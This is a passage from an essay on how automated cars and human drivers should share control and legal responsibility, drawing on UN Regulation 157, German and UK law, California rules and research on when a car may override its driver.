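Executive control could create more crumple zones if it came with a duty to notice every context gap. After a crash at the closure, a lawyer could argue that the commuter should have spoken up because she had passed the crew that morning. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for what she does, such as knowingly making a false report or seizing the wheel recklessly, than for what she fails to remember. If she says nothing because she is asleep in a car that allows sleeping, the company should answer for the result.

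The drawback is that a person with no duty has less reason to pay attention. But a company that can't blame its passengers has more reason to get information about road closures from the agencies that order them, and those agencies are a more dependable source than a drowsy passenger.

### How current rules divide authority

UN Regulation 157 gives the driver of a Level 3 car the last word in most disagreements. She can override the system by steering or braking firmly enough to show that she means to, but the system may weaken or suppress her input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. If she doesn't respond to a takeover request, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. The regulation remains in force in 2026, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that it now covers heavy vehicles too.

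The regulation sets technical requirements and leaves the driver's legal duties to each country. German law requires her to take over when the system issues a takeover request, and also when she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. If the system's design domain excludes road works, a commuter in Germany who remembers the closure must take over without waiting for a request. This is close to a legal duty to fill a context gap, but it covers only facts that put the car outside its permitted conditions.

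The United Kingdom divides responsibility differently. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person who sits in the driver's seat while an approved system drives is a "user-in-charge". She can take control, but she isn't criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. Her immunity ends if she takes over, or if she ignores a takeover request until its notice period runs out. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and passengers' seat belts. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter benchmark than the crash studies use. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 the immunity is not yet available.

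The British rule largely avoids the crumple zone, but it may discourage people from using what they know. The commuter keeps her immunity if she does nothing about the closure, but if she takes the wheel and brakes in front of the motorcycle, she becomes the driver and may have to answer for the crash. It would be sensible for her to tell the car about the lane instead. But lawmakers wrote these rules mainly with the wheel and pedals in mind, and left it unclear how far she would be responsible for a mistaken report.

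In a driverless taxi, a passenger can choose the destination or ask to get out early, but the company decides how the car drives, within the limits of its permit. Since July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The state can also restrict or suspend the permit, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. These rules make it fairly clear that the company answers for the result. A commuter in the back seat has no legal responsibility for the driving, but she also has no formal way to contribute what she knows.

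### When the machine should overrule the person

A car sometimes detects a danger that the driver has missed. She may start to change lanes with a motorcycle in her blind spot, or fail to notice that the traffic ahead has stopped. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, divides such mistakes into doing something the situation rules out and failing to do something it requires. A warning leaves the decision with the driver, but she may not have time to act on it. Inagaki argues that the car may then take authority from her without her permission.

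That argument was hard to reconcile with the Vienna Convention, which requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". An amendment that took effect in 2022 allows an approved automated driving system to satisfy the requirement for a driver. The amendment doesn't cover an ordinary car whose emergency brake acts against the driver's wishes, so the design of the brake still matters.

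Inagaki calls a system "hard protection" if the driver can't override it and "soft protection" if she can. Emergency braking is usually soft. The UN rules for cars require that the driver be able to interrupt it with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. Inagaki says drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, though it may fail to prevent their mistakes.

Japanese officials once worried that drivers would stop watching the road if cars could prevent crashes by themselves, so early systems there only reduced the damage. Inagaki doubted that emergency braking would have this effect. It acts so rarely that drivers can't get used to relying on it, and it lasts only a few seconds, so it gives them no free time. The European Union now requires emergency braking in new cars.

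Maurer, Erbach and colleagues go further in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, arguing that a car should intervene whenever it detects an accident it can avoid. They had 24 people drive a simulator that overruled them twice. Just as the driver pulled out at one junction, the car braked and steered to avoid a speeding police car. At another, the driver was writing a message and had missed the sign for a left turn, so the car braked hard and made the turn.

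These overrides deserve very different treatment. The police car was about to hit the driver, and there was no time to explain. Missing the turn would have added a few minutes to the trip, whereas braking hard at the last moment could surprise whoever was behind. A car shouldn't take control from a driver just to save her a detour, even if its route is correct.

Emergency braking and the commuter's warning both rest on the principle that whoever has the decisive fact should be able to prevent the harm when there is no time to share it. This justifies hard protection in a narrow set of cases, where the sensors directly detect what the driver is about to hit. Suppose the commuter is driving in the right lane herself, remembers the closure and steers left toward a motorcycle beside her. The car should block the steering and brake, which protects the rider and still keeps the commuter out of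 the cones.
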